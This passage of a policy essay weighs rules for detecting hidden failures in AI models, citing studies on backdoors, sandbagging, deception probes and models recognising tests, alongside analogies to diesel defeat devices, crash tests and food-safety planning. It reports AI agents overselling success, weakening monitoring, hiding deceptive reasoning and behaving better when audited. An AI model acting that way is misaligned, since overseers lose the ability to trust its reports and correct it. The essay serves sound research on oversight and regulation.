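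A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at a tolerable false-alarm rate. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by agents under pressure, tested a probe for false statements that had an AUC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. It would pass a rule requiring an AUC of 0.95 even if it missed four in five deceptive runs in use. AUC suited TrojAI, which adopted it as its main measure to compare detectors without penalising teams for badly calibrated probabilities. A legal standard has to fix the false-alarm rate first and then set the detection rate.

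The rule also has to define the failure narrowly. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) notes that earlier deception probes often flagged fiction and role-play. A standard for lies should cover something like false statements to a user about the model's own actions. The sound examples should include stories, so that a probe that only detects invented content will fail.

### Detection without correction

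A developer can detect a failure and still be unable to fix it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied medical triage, the task of picking out patients who need urgent care. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 400 short cases, 144 of them hazardous. The model identified 65 of the hazardous cases (45%) in its written answers, but a probe reading its internal activity separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%.

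The researchers then tried four ways of using internal information to correct the missed cases. They tried one of the four on a second model, built around labelled medical concepts.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting labelled concepts (second model) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Adjusting sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching activity at one layer | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
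| Pushing activity towards that of correct detections, at high strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Adjusting concepts worked no better than adjusting random ones. Only the last method showed a clear gain. It would have raised the number of hazards found from 65 to 80, leaving 64 patients in danger.

The probe's score probably overstates how well it detects hazards. Physicians wrote half of the cases for the study, and the other half were real patient messages. The physician-written half contained 132 of the 144 hazards, while most of the harmless cases were real messages. A probe that only recognised which half a case came from would have an AUC of about 83%. The gap between reading and correcting is still large, but a regulator should not take 98.2% as the detection rate to expect in a clinic.

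Basu and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act and draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration assume that people who can see a model's errors can correct them. Their results are a good reason not to write that assumption into a detection standard. If the law required only a probe with a high AUC, this system could pass while missing more than half the hazards.

A hospital could leave the model's answer unchanged and send every case the probe flags to a nurse, so the law need not require developers to repair the model from the inside. The outcomes that matter to patients are the share of hazardous cases that reach a clinician in time and the number of harmless cases that take up the clinician's attention. Under a rule based on these outcomes, improvements from the nurse, the probe or any future repair method would count equally.

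For sandbagging, a rule should require a different outcome, because recovering a model's hidden abilities works better than detecting that it hid them. A regulator that wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon needs the model's full score more than an explanation of why the first score was low. A rule could therefore require developers to recover hidden abilities without requiring them to determine which models were sandbagging.

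For backdoors, detection is a better target than removal because removal is unreliable. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success it eliminated by the share of ordinary performance it preserved. On one leaderboard for language models, the trigger still worked about 66% of the time after the top-ranked repair. Until repairs improve, the natural response to finding a backdoor is to reject the model, as NASA rejects a cracked part.

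### Pass marks, failure by failure

The table shows what a rule-writer could defend on this evidence. The numbers are proposals, and all concern planted failures, which may differ from failures that arise naturally.

| Failure | Pass mark that the results support | Main obstacle to a stricter one |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors in small, specialised models | Above 90% detection with 95% confidence, for each type of model, on sealed tests that include weak backdoors | TrojAI's AUC scores do not give detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate |
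| Backdoors in language models | None yet; publish results for strong and weak backdoors separately | Tiny test sets and possible collapse on weak backdoors |
| Sandbagging | No mark for detection; recover each planted model's score to within 5 percentage points of its unlocked score | Evidence from only two models in the final game, of a kind that may be easy to unlock |
| Hidden objectives and habits | None yet; publish success for each behaviour and count wrong guesses | No sound models in the tests, and 58% success at best in the largest one |
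| False denials of a hidden goal | None for clearing a model; treat an alarm as a reason to investigate | Detection can fall from 94% to 2% when the setting changes |
| Sabotage by a working agent | At a fixed false-alarm rate, catch at least as many harmful steps as the best available text monitor | Tests used agents that researchers had told to misbehave |
| Missed hazards in a task such as triage | A maximum share of hazards missed by the whole system, including its human staff | The right maximum depends on the task |

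The pass mark for small models needs a false-alarm ceiling before it can become law. NIST could set this ceiling without training any new models, because it has the sealed models and the detectors that teams submitted. It could set each detector to a false-alarm rate of 1%, 5% and 10% in turn, count the backdoors caught, and choose the lowest rate at which at least one detector passes. If none passes at 10%, the pass mark is too high for that type of model.

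For sabotage, the rule should set the false-alarm rate per task, because an agent may take dozens of steps to finish one. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps would interrupt about 40% of honest 50-step tasks if its errors were independent. The relative mark in the table has the advantage of rising automatically as text monitors improve, and a developer could meet it with either kind of monitor.

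## When the outcome cannot be measured

The pass marks that current evidence supports all depend on failures that researchers created for a test. Legislatures care more about failures that nobody created on purpose, and a sceptic could argue that this difference undermines performance rules for interpretability altogether. The argument has four steps:

1. A performance rule works only if the score tracks the outcome the legislature wants.
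2. Researchers have confirmed few natural cases of a model hiding a failure, so detection methods have to earn their scores on stand-ins such as planted failures.
3. Nobody knows how well success on stand-ins predicts success on natural failures.
4. A developer that passes may therefore have shown little about the model it wants to release.

### How far the premises hold

The score has to track the outcome. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) uses real cases to show that performance rules can work badly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. However, the tracking doesn't have to be perfect. If a regulator knew that detection methods caught half as many natural failures as planted ones, it could discount every score by half. It cannot make that correction when the size of the gap is unknown.

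Whether natural cases are scarce depends on how well hidden the failure is. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) searched 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents for two kinds of misbehaviour: overselling success, and weakening review or monitoring without the user's permission. In the public dataset, 1.8% of sessions (about 86) contained severe overselling and 1.9% (about 95) contained severe evasion of monitoring. One agent announced that it had converted a set of software tests, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert. A second dataset, from the research lab Transluce's own work, contained almost no severe cases.

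A test for 90% detection needs 29 cases, and Zhang's collection has ninety. But Zhang found them by having a language model read the transcripts, so the collection contains only failures that are visible in the text. A high score on them would not show that a method can find a backdoor that has never been triggered, and natural cases of such hidden failures are scarce.

Doubts about stand-ins are also reasonable. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* warns that findings from simplified tasks and small models may not transfer to realistic settings. Planted failures may be easier to detect than natural ones, because training a model on one narrow fault may leave an unusually clear trace inside it. They could also be harder to detect, because a red team tries to hide them and a natural failure may not be hidden.

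Zhang's collection could help measure part of the gap. A developer could train a coding agent to overstate its success, tune a detector on that agent, and then run the detector on the natural sessions. If the detector caught 90% of the planted cases but only 40% of the natural ones, the regulator would know roughly how much to discount detection rates on planted cases for that type of failure. The same discount might not apply to sandbagging or backdoors.

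A failed test is informative even when the gap is unknown. If a method misses most of the backdoors in a fair test, a regulator has little reason to trust it when it finds none in a new model. A regulator can therefore use the test to reject poor methods, even though a pass does not prove safety.

### Air bags and crash-test dummies

Planted failures stand in for real ones, much as crash-test dummies stand in for people. Regulators rely on dummies to approve cars, so it may seem unfair to reject planted failures for being artificial.

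Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, reply that crash tests have a theory behind them. Engineers know which factors matter in a crash, such as speed and the car's construction, so they can expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand a slower one. Nobody has a comparable theory of what determines a language model's output. A good score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, therefore doesn't guarantee good answers to questions outside the set.

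To show how fragile safety scores are, researchers took 160 dangerous requests based on an existing safety benchmark and prepared 20 versions of each, changing only the wording and formatting of the instructions around the request. They gave these to 11 models and used another model to judge whether each answer was a proper refusal. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between versions, and for one by as much as 20%. In some cases a model refused one version and answered another that differed only in capital letters, punctuation and a few words of the introduction.

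These were fairly small open models. A regulator could address this weakness by asking every question in 20 ways and counting the worst answer, but it could not do this for a factor nobody had thought to vary. Stanovsky and colleagues would instead require human oversight and audits of real outputs for high-risk uses, and warnings to users for the rest. Their proposal suits errors a person can recognise, but a reviewer reading ordinary outputs would learn nothing about a backdoor until someone triggered it.

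The history of air bags shows gaps in the theory behind crash tests. According to Cary Coglianese's essay in The Regulatory Review, *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, the original American test simulated a severe crash using dummies the size of an average adult man. Manufacturers designed air bags that passed the test and protected many people. But the same air bags killed numerous children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents, because they inflated at a speed meant for a larger body. Regulators later required tests with dummies of several sizes.

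Regulators could correct the mistake because the deaths were visible. Once investigators knew who had died, they could use physics to explain why, and regulators could use the range of human body sizes to decide which dummies to add. The value of crash tests therefore depends on the record of real crashes as well as on physics.

Planted failures, like the original dummy, represent what testers already know how to make, such as a password that unlocks a hidden ability or a habit instilled by training on invented documents. A developer can add to them when real use reveals something new. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a model trained for very long tasks to a limited group of its staff. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests from those failures.

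The comparison does not hold for hidden failures, which produce no accident record and can take forms that nobody has listed. Better theory could make up for the missing accident data, but Stanovsky and colleagues observe that this would require major breakthroughs in interpretability. A detection rule meant to promote interpretability is therefore partly circular, because researchers would need some of the understanding it is meant to promote to know that a planted deception works like a natural one inside the model.

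### Diesel engines that behaved differently under test

A test can also contain all the right conditions and still fail because the product behaves differently during the test. In the 1990s, American makers of heavy-duty diesel engines had to meet a limit on nitrogen oxides in a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. They programmed their engines to pass the test but to switch, after some time on the open road, to settings that improved performance and fuel economy and polluted more.

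Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the excess at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. By one estimate, the excess equalled the emissions of 65 million extra cars a year. The manufacturers settled with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1998 for $83 million, a record for the agency at the time.

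Volkswagen then did much the same with its diesel cars for nearly seven years. Its software apparently detected when a car was connected to laboratory equipment. On the road, the cars emitted more than 40 times the legal limit. Regulators discovered this only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagens in real driving. The company faced a $14.7 billion judgment.

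The law had already banned "defeat devices" that switch off emission controls outside the test, although the truck engine makers denied using them. After the Volkswagen case, the EPA added checks under ordinary driving conditions, and in 2017 the European Union began requiring road tests for new car models.

AI models can often distinguish a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real conversations and asked them which were which. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest model from each of three leading American companies did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had shown almost no such ability, then nearly caught up within a few months.

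Scores of this kind depend somewhat on the test's design. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in the models' judgements of real conversations came from which AI system had written the replies. They also measured what models can do when asked directly. A model with this ability might not use it during a task, or might use it without changing its behaviour.

### What changes when a model recognises a test

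*EvalDetectBench* did not examine whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and other studies disagree on this. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six behaved less safely in the tests, the opposite of what Volkswagen's cars did. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

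A small experiment found a pattern closer to Volkswagen's. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two of Anthropic's models in a setting that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7% when an added line stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also hinted at the purpose of the test, so the result may fit with what Hsu and Arnesen found. If so, auditors should take more care to hide what they are looking for than to hide that they are testing.

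*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned, meaning that it has goals the company did not intend. In the example, a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in 1% of tasks, chosen at random. The chance that it would pass 1,000 tests is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Passing them all would lower the company's estimate of the chance of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000.

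Now suppose that a misaligned assistant can always recognise a test and behaves well during it. It is certain to pass all 1,000 tests, as a sound assistant would, so the odds stay even, and another million tests of the same kind would not change them. The same clean record is strong evidence under one assumption and none under the other, and the company cannot tell from the record which assumption is right.

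Under a detection rule, a method that depends on the model's behaviour could pass if the planted models make no attempt to behave well during an audit. The same method could then find nothing in a release model that does make that attempt. The planting team should therefore include some models that act differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers trained such a model, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users.

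That possibility gives AI regulators an advantage that regulators using laboratory emissions tests lacked, since an inspector with access to a model may be able to suppress its recognition of the test directly. But AI also differs from cars in two ways that make regulation harder. First, a ban on defeat devices can punish engineers who deliberately write one, as Volkswagen's did, but there may be no such person when a model learns to recognise tests. OpenAI found that its models reasoned more about whether they were in a test after training intended only to improve their abilities. Second, a road test measures pollution directly at the tailpipe, but no instrument measures a hidden objective in a model already in use. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to track the difference between tests and real use, which is the nearest available substitute, though it covers only behaviour that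 someone can observe.

### Coglianese's four pitfalls

The diesel makers responded to the test regulators gave them, as firms under other performance rules have done. Cary Coglianese identifies four pitfalls in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review. These can occur under any kind of rule, but performance rules may make some more likely by focusing attention on a narrow goal.

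**Conflict.** Flexible rules don't necessarily reduce disputes. Businesses and environmental groups have both repeatedly sued the EPA over its performance standards. Developers could find much to dispute in a numerical detection rule, especially if one missed backdoor out of 30 determined whether they could release a model. But they could challenge any costly rule, so the risk of conflict is only a weak argument against detection rules in particular.

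Flexible rules give dishonest firms room to evade them, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. An AI developer could obtain the method used to plant the failures, or discard unsuccessful attempts without reporting them. Sealed tests and a limit on retries would prevent much of this.

**Teaching to the test.** A firm can also meet the rule's requirements without cheating and still miss its purpose. If the score depends on planted backdoors, developers will concentrate on finding the kind that testers plant. Detectors built for one round of TrojAI often did not work well in the next, although their designers had broken no rules. This is the most serious pitfall for a detection rule because nobody can measure how well skill at finding planted backdoors extends to natural failures.

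**Tunnel vision.** A rule with a single goal can undermine other goals. American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Many adults also struggled to open them, so they left the containers open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open them.

AI presents a problem much like that of the medicine containers. If a regulator scores developers on how few signs of deception their models show, developers can train the models not to show those signs. Kovařík and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which a model penalised for deceptive reasoning eventually learned to hide the reasoning but continued the bad behaviour. A rule should therefore never reward a release model merely for triggering a deception detector less often. Even then, a developer could use the detector during training and weaken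 the signal it relies on, so the regulator would need to test the detector on models trained the same way.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

A performance rule can go wrong even when there is no test to teach to. To encourage innovation, New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with the Building Act 1991 and a performance-based code that took effect in January 1993. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that builders could use "alternative solutions" if officials judged, from comparisons, tests and expert advice, that these met the code. The Act also allowed private certifiers to compete with local councils for inspection work.

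In the mid-1990s a Mediterranean style of house became popular in New Zealand. These houses had no eaves to keep rain off the walls, and their cladding often had no cavity behind it to drain water. From 1995 many also had untreated timber frames. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and its heavy rain often comes with strong wind. Water got in through cracks and joints, could not get out, and rotted the frames.

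The accountancy firm PwC estimated in 2009 that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes built from 1992 to 2008 had the problem. Its consensus forecast was 42,000 homes, at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion. According to *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012), many see the episode as a classic example of how not to introduce performance-based regulation.

Layton warns against treating NZ$11.3 billion as the cost of the new rules. In 1991 prices the figure is about NZ$5.6 billion, before allowing for repairs being spread over many years. A fair estimate would also subtract the cost of leaks that would have happened under the old rules and the savings from cheaper and more varied construction. Layton thinks the change could conceivably even have brought a net benefit. The episode is therefore better evidence of how a vague outcome rule can fail than of how much such rules cost overall.

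One defence of the performance code, published in the trade magazine Building Today, is that none of the leaky buildings complied with it. If that is right, the code required the correct outcome, but officials approved thousands of houses that did not achieve it. When they approved them, they had no reliable way to tell whether a new kind of wall would stay dry for years. A requirement is of little use in deciding whether a house may be built if officials can check it only after years of rain.

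Information about failures also travelled slowly. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* criticises the weak feedback from local authorities and the lack of clear responsibility for identifying failures. It recommends a central authority for the building code and more precise durability requirements. Mumford explores whether officials could have had earlier warning if they had treated the new regime as an experiment. To do so, they would presumably have had to decide in advance what to monitor and what result would make them change course.

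The Building Act 2004 required bodies that approve buildings to obtain accreditation. When Layton wrote, 69 councils were accredited and no private organisation was. A review in 2009 found that many designers thought builders were responsible for meeting the code, while builders thought councils were. The government decided to spell out their duties in law. It also agreed to pay a quarter of the repair costs for owners who joined a settlement scheme, with participating councils paying another quarter.

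Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires systems to be "sufficiently transparent", is as vague as New Zealand's code. Responsibility could become just as confused. A bank might assume that the developer of its credit-scoring model had checked it for hidden faults, while the developer assumed that the bank would notice any problems in use.

Rot in a house eventually becomes obvious to the owner, and houses fail one at a time, but a hidden fault in a widely used AI model exists in every copy and could go unnoticed until someone triggers it. Developers replace their models often, so a model may be out of use before anyone learns whether approving it was a mistake. But if developers learn of a fault in time, they can withdraw or correct the model centrally, which was never possible with 42,000 houses.

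### Failures too rare to test for

Some outcomes have a precise definition and a good test, but the test would take too long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines software on which lives depend, such as flight controls. Its example is a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours between failures, on average. The table shows how long testers would have to wait to see one failure.

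| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They then considered two shortcuts. Engineers can record how much a program's failure rate falls as they fix each bug, and extrapolate. For one real program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last would be so rare that it would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

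The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system's probability of failure would be about one in 100 million per hour. But if the versions tend to make the same mistakes, it could be as high as about 1% per hour. In an earlier experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

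The same problem affects a plan to use several detection methods on an AI model, since methods that depend on the same trace inside the model may all miss the same backdoor. A regulator can use planted failures to check whether the methods fail independently, but Butler and Finelli warn that independence observed at ordinary failure rates may not hold at extremely low ones. For systems that reliable, an experiment can disprove independence but can't confirm it.

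No single accident prompted this work, which mainly discouraged regulators from demanding numbers that nobody could verify. Butler and Finelli thought the only choices were to accept a lower, testable level of reliability or to give up trying to prove the higher one by experiment. Standards bodies have been similarly cautious. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because no available method inspired enough confidence. It adds that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, describes extremely high reliability as difficult to demonstrate by testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

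AI developers have some advantages over aircraft engineers. They can run thousands of copies of a model in parallel, and a test conversation takes seconds. About three million independent test conversations with no harmful behavior would give 95% confidence that the model does something harmful in at most one conversation in a million. A large developer could run that many. But at that rate, a model used in a billion conversations a week would still cause about 1,000 harmful incidents a week. Showing with the same confidence that it causes at most one a week would take about three billion tests.

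These calculations assume that test conversations resemble real ones and that every conversation carries the same small risk. Neither assumption holds for a backdoor triggered by a random password, because ordinary conversations would never contain the password but an attacker could use it every time. Testers also need to recognise harmful answers. They can compare flight software's outputs with a specification, but a model's skilful lie may look like any other answer.

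The rarity of disasters is less of an obstacle to a rule on detecting planted failures than to a rule that limits the number of disasters. But a regulator cannot calculate how likely a disaster is from the detection rate alone, because it would also need to know how often natural failures arise and how closely they resemble the planted ones.

### Why "we found nothing" is hardest to score

Most honest developers will probably report most of the time that they looked for hidden failures and found none. A regulator can investigate a reported failure by trying the suspected trigger, asking another team to repeat the analysis, or retraining the model to see whether the behaviour disappears, but a clean report contains no specific finding to test. The model may be sound, the method may have been too weak, the auditors may have looked for the wrong failure, or the model may have recognised the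 audit.

Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and a method wrongly flags 1% of sound models. The table shows the chance that a model is faulty when the method has not flagged it.

| Share of natural faults that the method catches | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 1% | 10% |

In the top row, the clean report reduces the risk by a factor of nine. In the bottom row, it leaves the risk unchanged because the method flags faulty models no more often than sound ones. The developer would file the same report in every row. A test with planted failures can show that a method catches 90% of them, but the value of the report depends on the share of natural faults the method catches, and nobody has measured that share for most hidden failures. Developers have little incentive to measure it because they have commercial reasons to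 prefer a clean report.

A clean report is even harder to interpret when the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated its audits as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company reported that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of how much it changed the model's behaviour or in which direction. Readers therefore know that the audit's results need some adjustment, but not how much, or whether the model would behave better or worse in real use.

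A regulator could use blind controls to make clean reports easier to score. An approved team would give the auditors the release model and several altered copies, some with planted failures and others with only harmless changes, without revealing which was which. The regulator would accept "we found nothing" about the release model only if the same auditors, using the same method in the same weeks, had found the planted failures. This would expose a careless audit or a method that had stopped working on the newest models. Preparing new copies for every release would add cost.

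Blind controls would not reveal a natural failure that differs from all the planted ones, so the report should list the types of failure the controls covered. Auditors should also be free to withhold a verdict if they think the model behaved well only because it recognised the audit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions that one outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

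## Rules that require a documented process

A regulator that cannot score a report that found no problems can still use a management-based rule to regulate how the developer searched for them. Coglianese and Lazer classify rules by the stage of a firm's work they affect. Management-based rules apply to the firm's planning, prescriptive rules to its actions, and performance rules to its outputs. American bank regulators took a management-based approach in 2011, when they advised banks to document their financial models and have them checked by people who had not built them.

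### Food-safety planning, step by step

The best-known management-based rule is Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), which the US Department of Agriculture has required of meat and poultry processors since the 1990s. A plant that sells cooked chicken would follow these steps:

1. Draw a flow chart of production from the arrival of the raw meat onwards, list the hazards at each stage, such as bacteria, and assess how likely they are.
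2. Identify the critical control points, where the plant can eliminate a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. Cooking is one.
3. Set a limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature at the centre of the meat.
4. Write down how staff will check the limit, and how often.
5. If a batch misses the limit, find and remove the cause, take steps to prevent a repeat, and keep any unsafe meat off the market.
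6. Check whether the plan as a whole is working, and keep records of everything.

The plant chooses its own limits and methods. The department publishes guides with examples of hazards and responses, but they are not binding. A plant does not need approval for its plan before it starts work. Inspectors can read the plan and all the records, and take their own samples. A plant breaks the rule if its plan is inadequate or if it ships contaminated food, even if its paperwork is perfect.

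Coglianese and Lazer expect a documented-process requirement to make use of firms' own knowledge. They also expect that staff will more readily accept rules their own firm wrote, and that firms can experiment with cheaper or better controls.

### The same steps for a model's hidden failures

An interpretability version of HACCP would require a developer to plan a search for hidden failures. The table shows what the developer might record for sandbagging.

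| Step | Example entry |
|---|---|
| List the failures of concern | The model may hide its knowledge of biology during safety tests |
| Say which analyses could reveal each one | Run a deception probe during the test; train a copy of the model on a few correct answers and compare the scores |
| Run the analyses | Model version, settings, staff, dates and all results, including failed runs |
| Record what they could have missed | The probe may miss a model that underperforms on only one topic |
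| Act on the findings | If training raises the score by more than 5 percentage points, use the higher score in the release decision and look for the cause |
| Submit to outside review | Give an outside team the records and enough access to repeat any analysis it chooses |

The fourth entry describes a gap that the probes showed in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game. A developer that must record such gaps will find it harder to present a clean result as proof of safety.

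The developer would struggle most to find an equivalent of the cooking temperature. Food scientists know how heat affects bacteria, so a plant that keeps to a suitable temperature has good reason to believe its chicken is safe. An interpretability plan can also contain limits, such as the 5 points in the table, but for most hidden failures nobody has shown that staying within a limit makes a model safe. An inspector would therefore have to judge the developer's reasoning as well as its measurements.

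### The case for leashes

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) makes the fullest argument for applying management-based rules to AI. It compares fixed requirements for a technique or a result to guardrails along a road, and management-based rules to a dog's leash, which allows some freedom to move but works only while a person holds the other end.

They first argue that a regulator who writes a fixed rule has to generalise, which works if the regulated products are fairly stable and their problems have well-understood causes. AI systems differ in purpose, architecture and training data, and many change after release. They also cause different kinds of harm. In 2018, a self-driving car in Arizona detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before killing her, but never classified her consistently. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that favoured men.

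Coglianese and Crum then argue that regulators know less than developers about where the risks lie, so a fixed rule can easily fail to achieve its aim. A ban on using race as an input would not end discrimination if a model could learn to discriminate by using postcodes, and it might even stop a developer from checking whether its model discriminates. Performance rules can also fail, because harmful outputs can be too numerous to list, too hard to define or almost impossible for an outsider to monitor. They conclude that the law should require developers to plan, test, check and correct their own work, with people supervising at every stage. Outside auditors could review the plans. They suggest that a review of the Arizona company's plan might have led to more night-time testing and prevented the crash.

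They make an exception for narrow uses. An AI-assisted braking system should presumably pass the same test as any other braking system. A regulator might also require a chatbot to give crisis line information when a user asks how to harm themselves. Such requirements can coexist with a broader duty to manage risk.

The point about variety is weaker for the largest language models, which are similar enough that a test for one kind of backdoor could reasonably apply to all of them. The point about measurement is much stronger. But both points concern the defects of other rules, and to recommend management-based rules, one also has to believe that a developer required to search for failures will search well. Coglianese and Crum accept that good results are never guaranteed, and say that a management-based rule may often be the only practical option for hidden or poorly defined harms. If so,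 its weaknesses affect how far a regulator should trust a completed plan, but they are not a reason to choose another rule.

### Evidence from pollution and food

Management-based rules appear to have reduced harm in at least two other fields. Coglianese and Crum cite a 2007 study by Bennear that linked state laws requiring pollution-prevention plans to lower toxic air pollution, and a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett that linked HACCP to a fall in food-borne illness.

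Both studies concern harms that are common enough to count. Coglianese and Lazer quote an official estimate of 76 million food-related illnesses and 5,000 deaths a year in the United States. Researchers can look for a change in such numbers after a rule takes effect, or compare places with and without the rule, though they must separate the rule's effect from other changes over the same period and other differences between the places. They could not run a similar study of an interpretability rule today, because nobody counts the hidden failures in released models.

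Part of the improvement in food safety may also come from the threat of testing rather than from planning. Processors under HACCP know that an inspector may test their meat and that contaminated shipments break the rule. An AI developer whose plan missed a hidden objective would face no comparable check on the product.

Chemical plants are a closer parallel. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators began to look for new ways to prevent such disasters. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration required firms that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong, write procedures to reduce the risk, and make sure staff follow them, even though most plants will never have such an accident.

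The National Academies reported a lack of systematic evidence, and that lack is hardest to remedy for rare disasters like these. Suppose an industry has one disaster every 20 years on average, and a new rule halves the risk. The chance of a decade without a disaster rises from about 61% to 78%. Such a decade is therefore likely whether or not the rule works, and one disaster would not prove that the rule had failed.

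The evidence therefore supports management-based rules for frequent, countable harms, but their effect on rare disasters is largely unknown. The same uncertainty applies to performance and prescriptive rules aimed at disasters, so it is not a reason to prefer either of them.

### A field without agreed good practice

Coglianese and Lazer note that regulators have to intervene at more stages under management-based rules than under other kinds, partly because it is often unclear what counts as good management. Food-processing regulators could draw on established knowledge about bacteria, but interpretability researchers are still changing their minds about which questions to ask.

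Anthropic's interpretability team, for example, aimed for years mainly at a full understanding of neural networks, by breaking them down into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that its priorities have "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model does not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

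Under a management-based rule, a developer could replace a circuit analysis with a new monitoring method and update its plan without waiting for a legislature to amend a statute. But a reviewer has no settled standard for judging the new plan. If one developer proposes two probes and another proposes a month of circuit analysis, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether either plan is adequate.

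Regulators could use the plans to develop the missing standard. An agency that reads every large developer's plan can see which analyses found problems, which missed problems that emerged later, and which failures only one company listed. It could publish what it learned as non-binding guidance, as the Department of Agriculture did for food. This would take years, and the agency would have few cases to learn from because there are so few large developers. But a duty to list failures and admit gaps could start before the standard is ready, as could access and record-keeping rules.

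### Paperwork without safety

Critics can object that a firm may produce a complete file without becoming any safer, for example if it leaves a hazard off its list. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 without considering the platforms on which contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. When Anthropic later discovered the gap, it thought it very unlikely that the conversations had increased real-world risk, partly because most were short, but it raised its assessment of the risk as of February from very low to low. It also concluded that similar problems were more likely to exist.

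An inspector who only checked that Anthropic had assessed every risk surface on its list would have missed the gap in February. Documentation did help afterwards, because readers could compare the corrected rating with the original. A rule should therefore require developers to report omissions they discover later and explain how these change their earlier conclusions.

A firm can also write a good plan and not act on it. Coglianese and Lazer use a decision tree to analyse the choices that regulators face when they design such rules. In a two-stage version, the firm first decides whether to plan, then whether to implement its plan. Four quantities determine what it does:

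- *C* is the cost of planning.
- *P* is the expected penalty for not planning.
- *Q* is the expected penalty for planning but not implementing.
- *V* is the firm's own payoff from implementing the plan, which is negative if implementation costs more than it saves.

Without a plan, the firm loses *P*. If it plans but does not act, it loses *C* + *Q*. If it plans and acts, it ends up with *V* − *C*. The table uses invented figures in millions of dollars, with a planning cost of 2 throughout.

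| Situation | *P* | *Q* | *V* | No plan | Plan only | Plan and act | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting saves money | 8 | 3 | +3 | −8 | −5 | +1 | Plan and act |
| Acting is expensive | 8 | 3 | −10 | −8 | −5 | −12 | Plan only |
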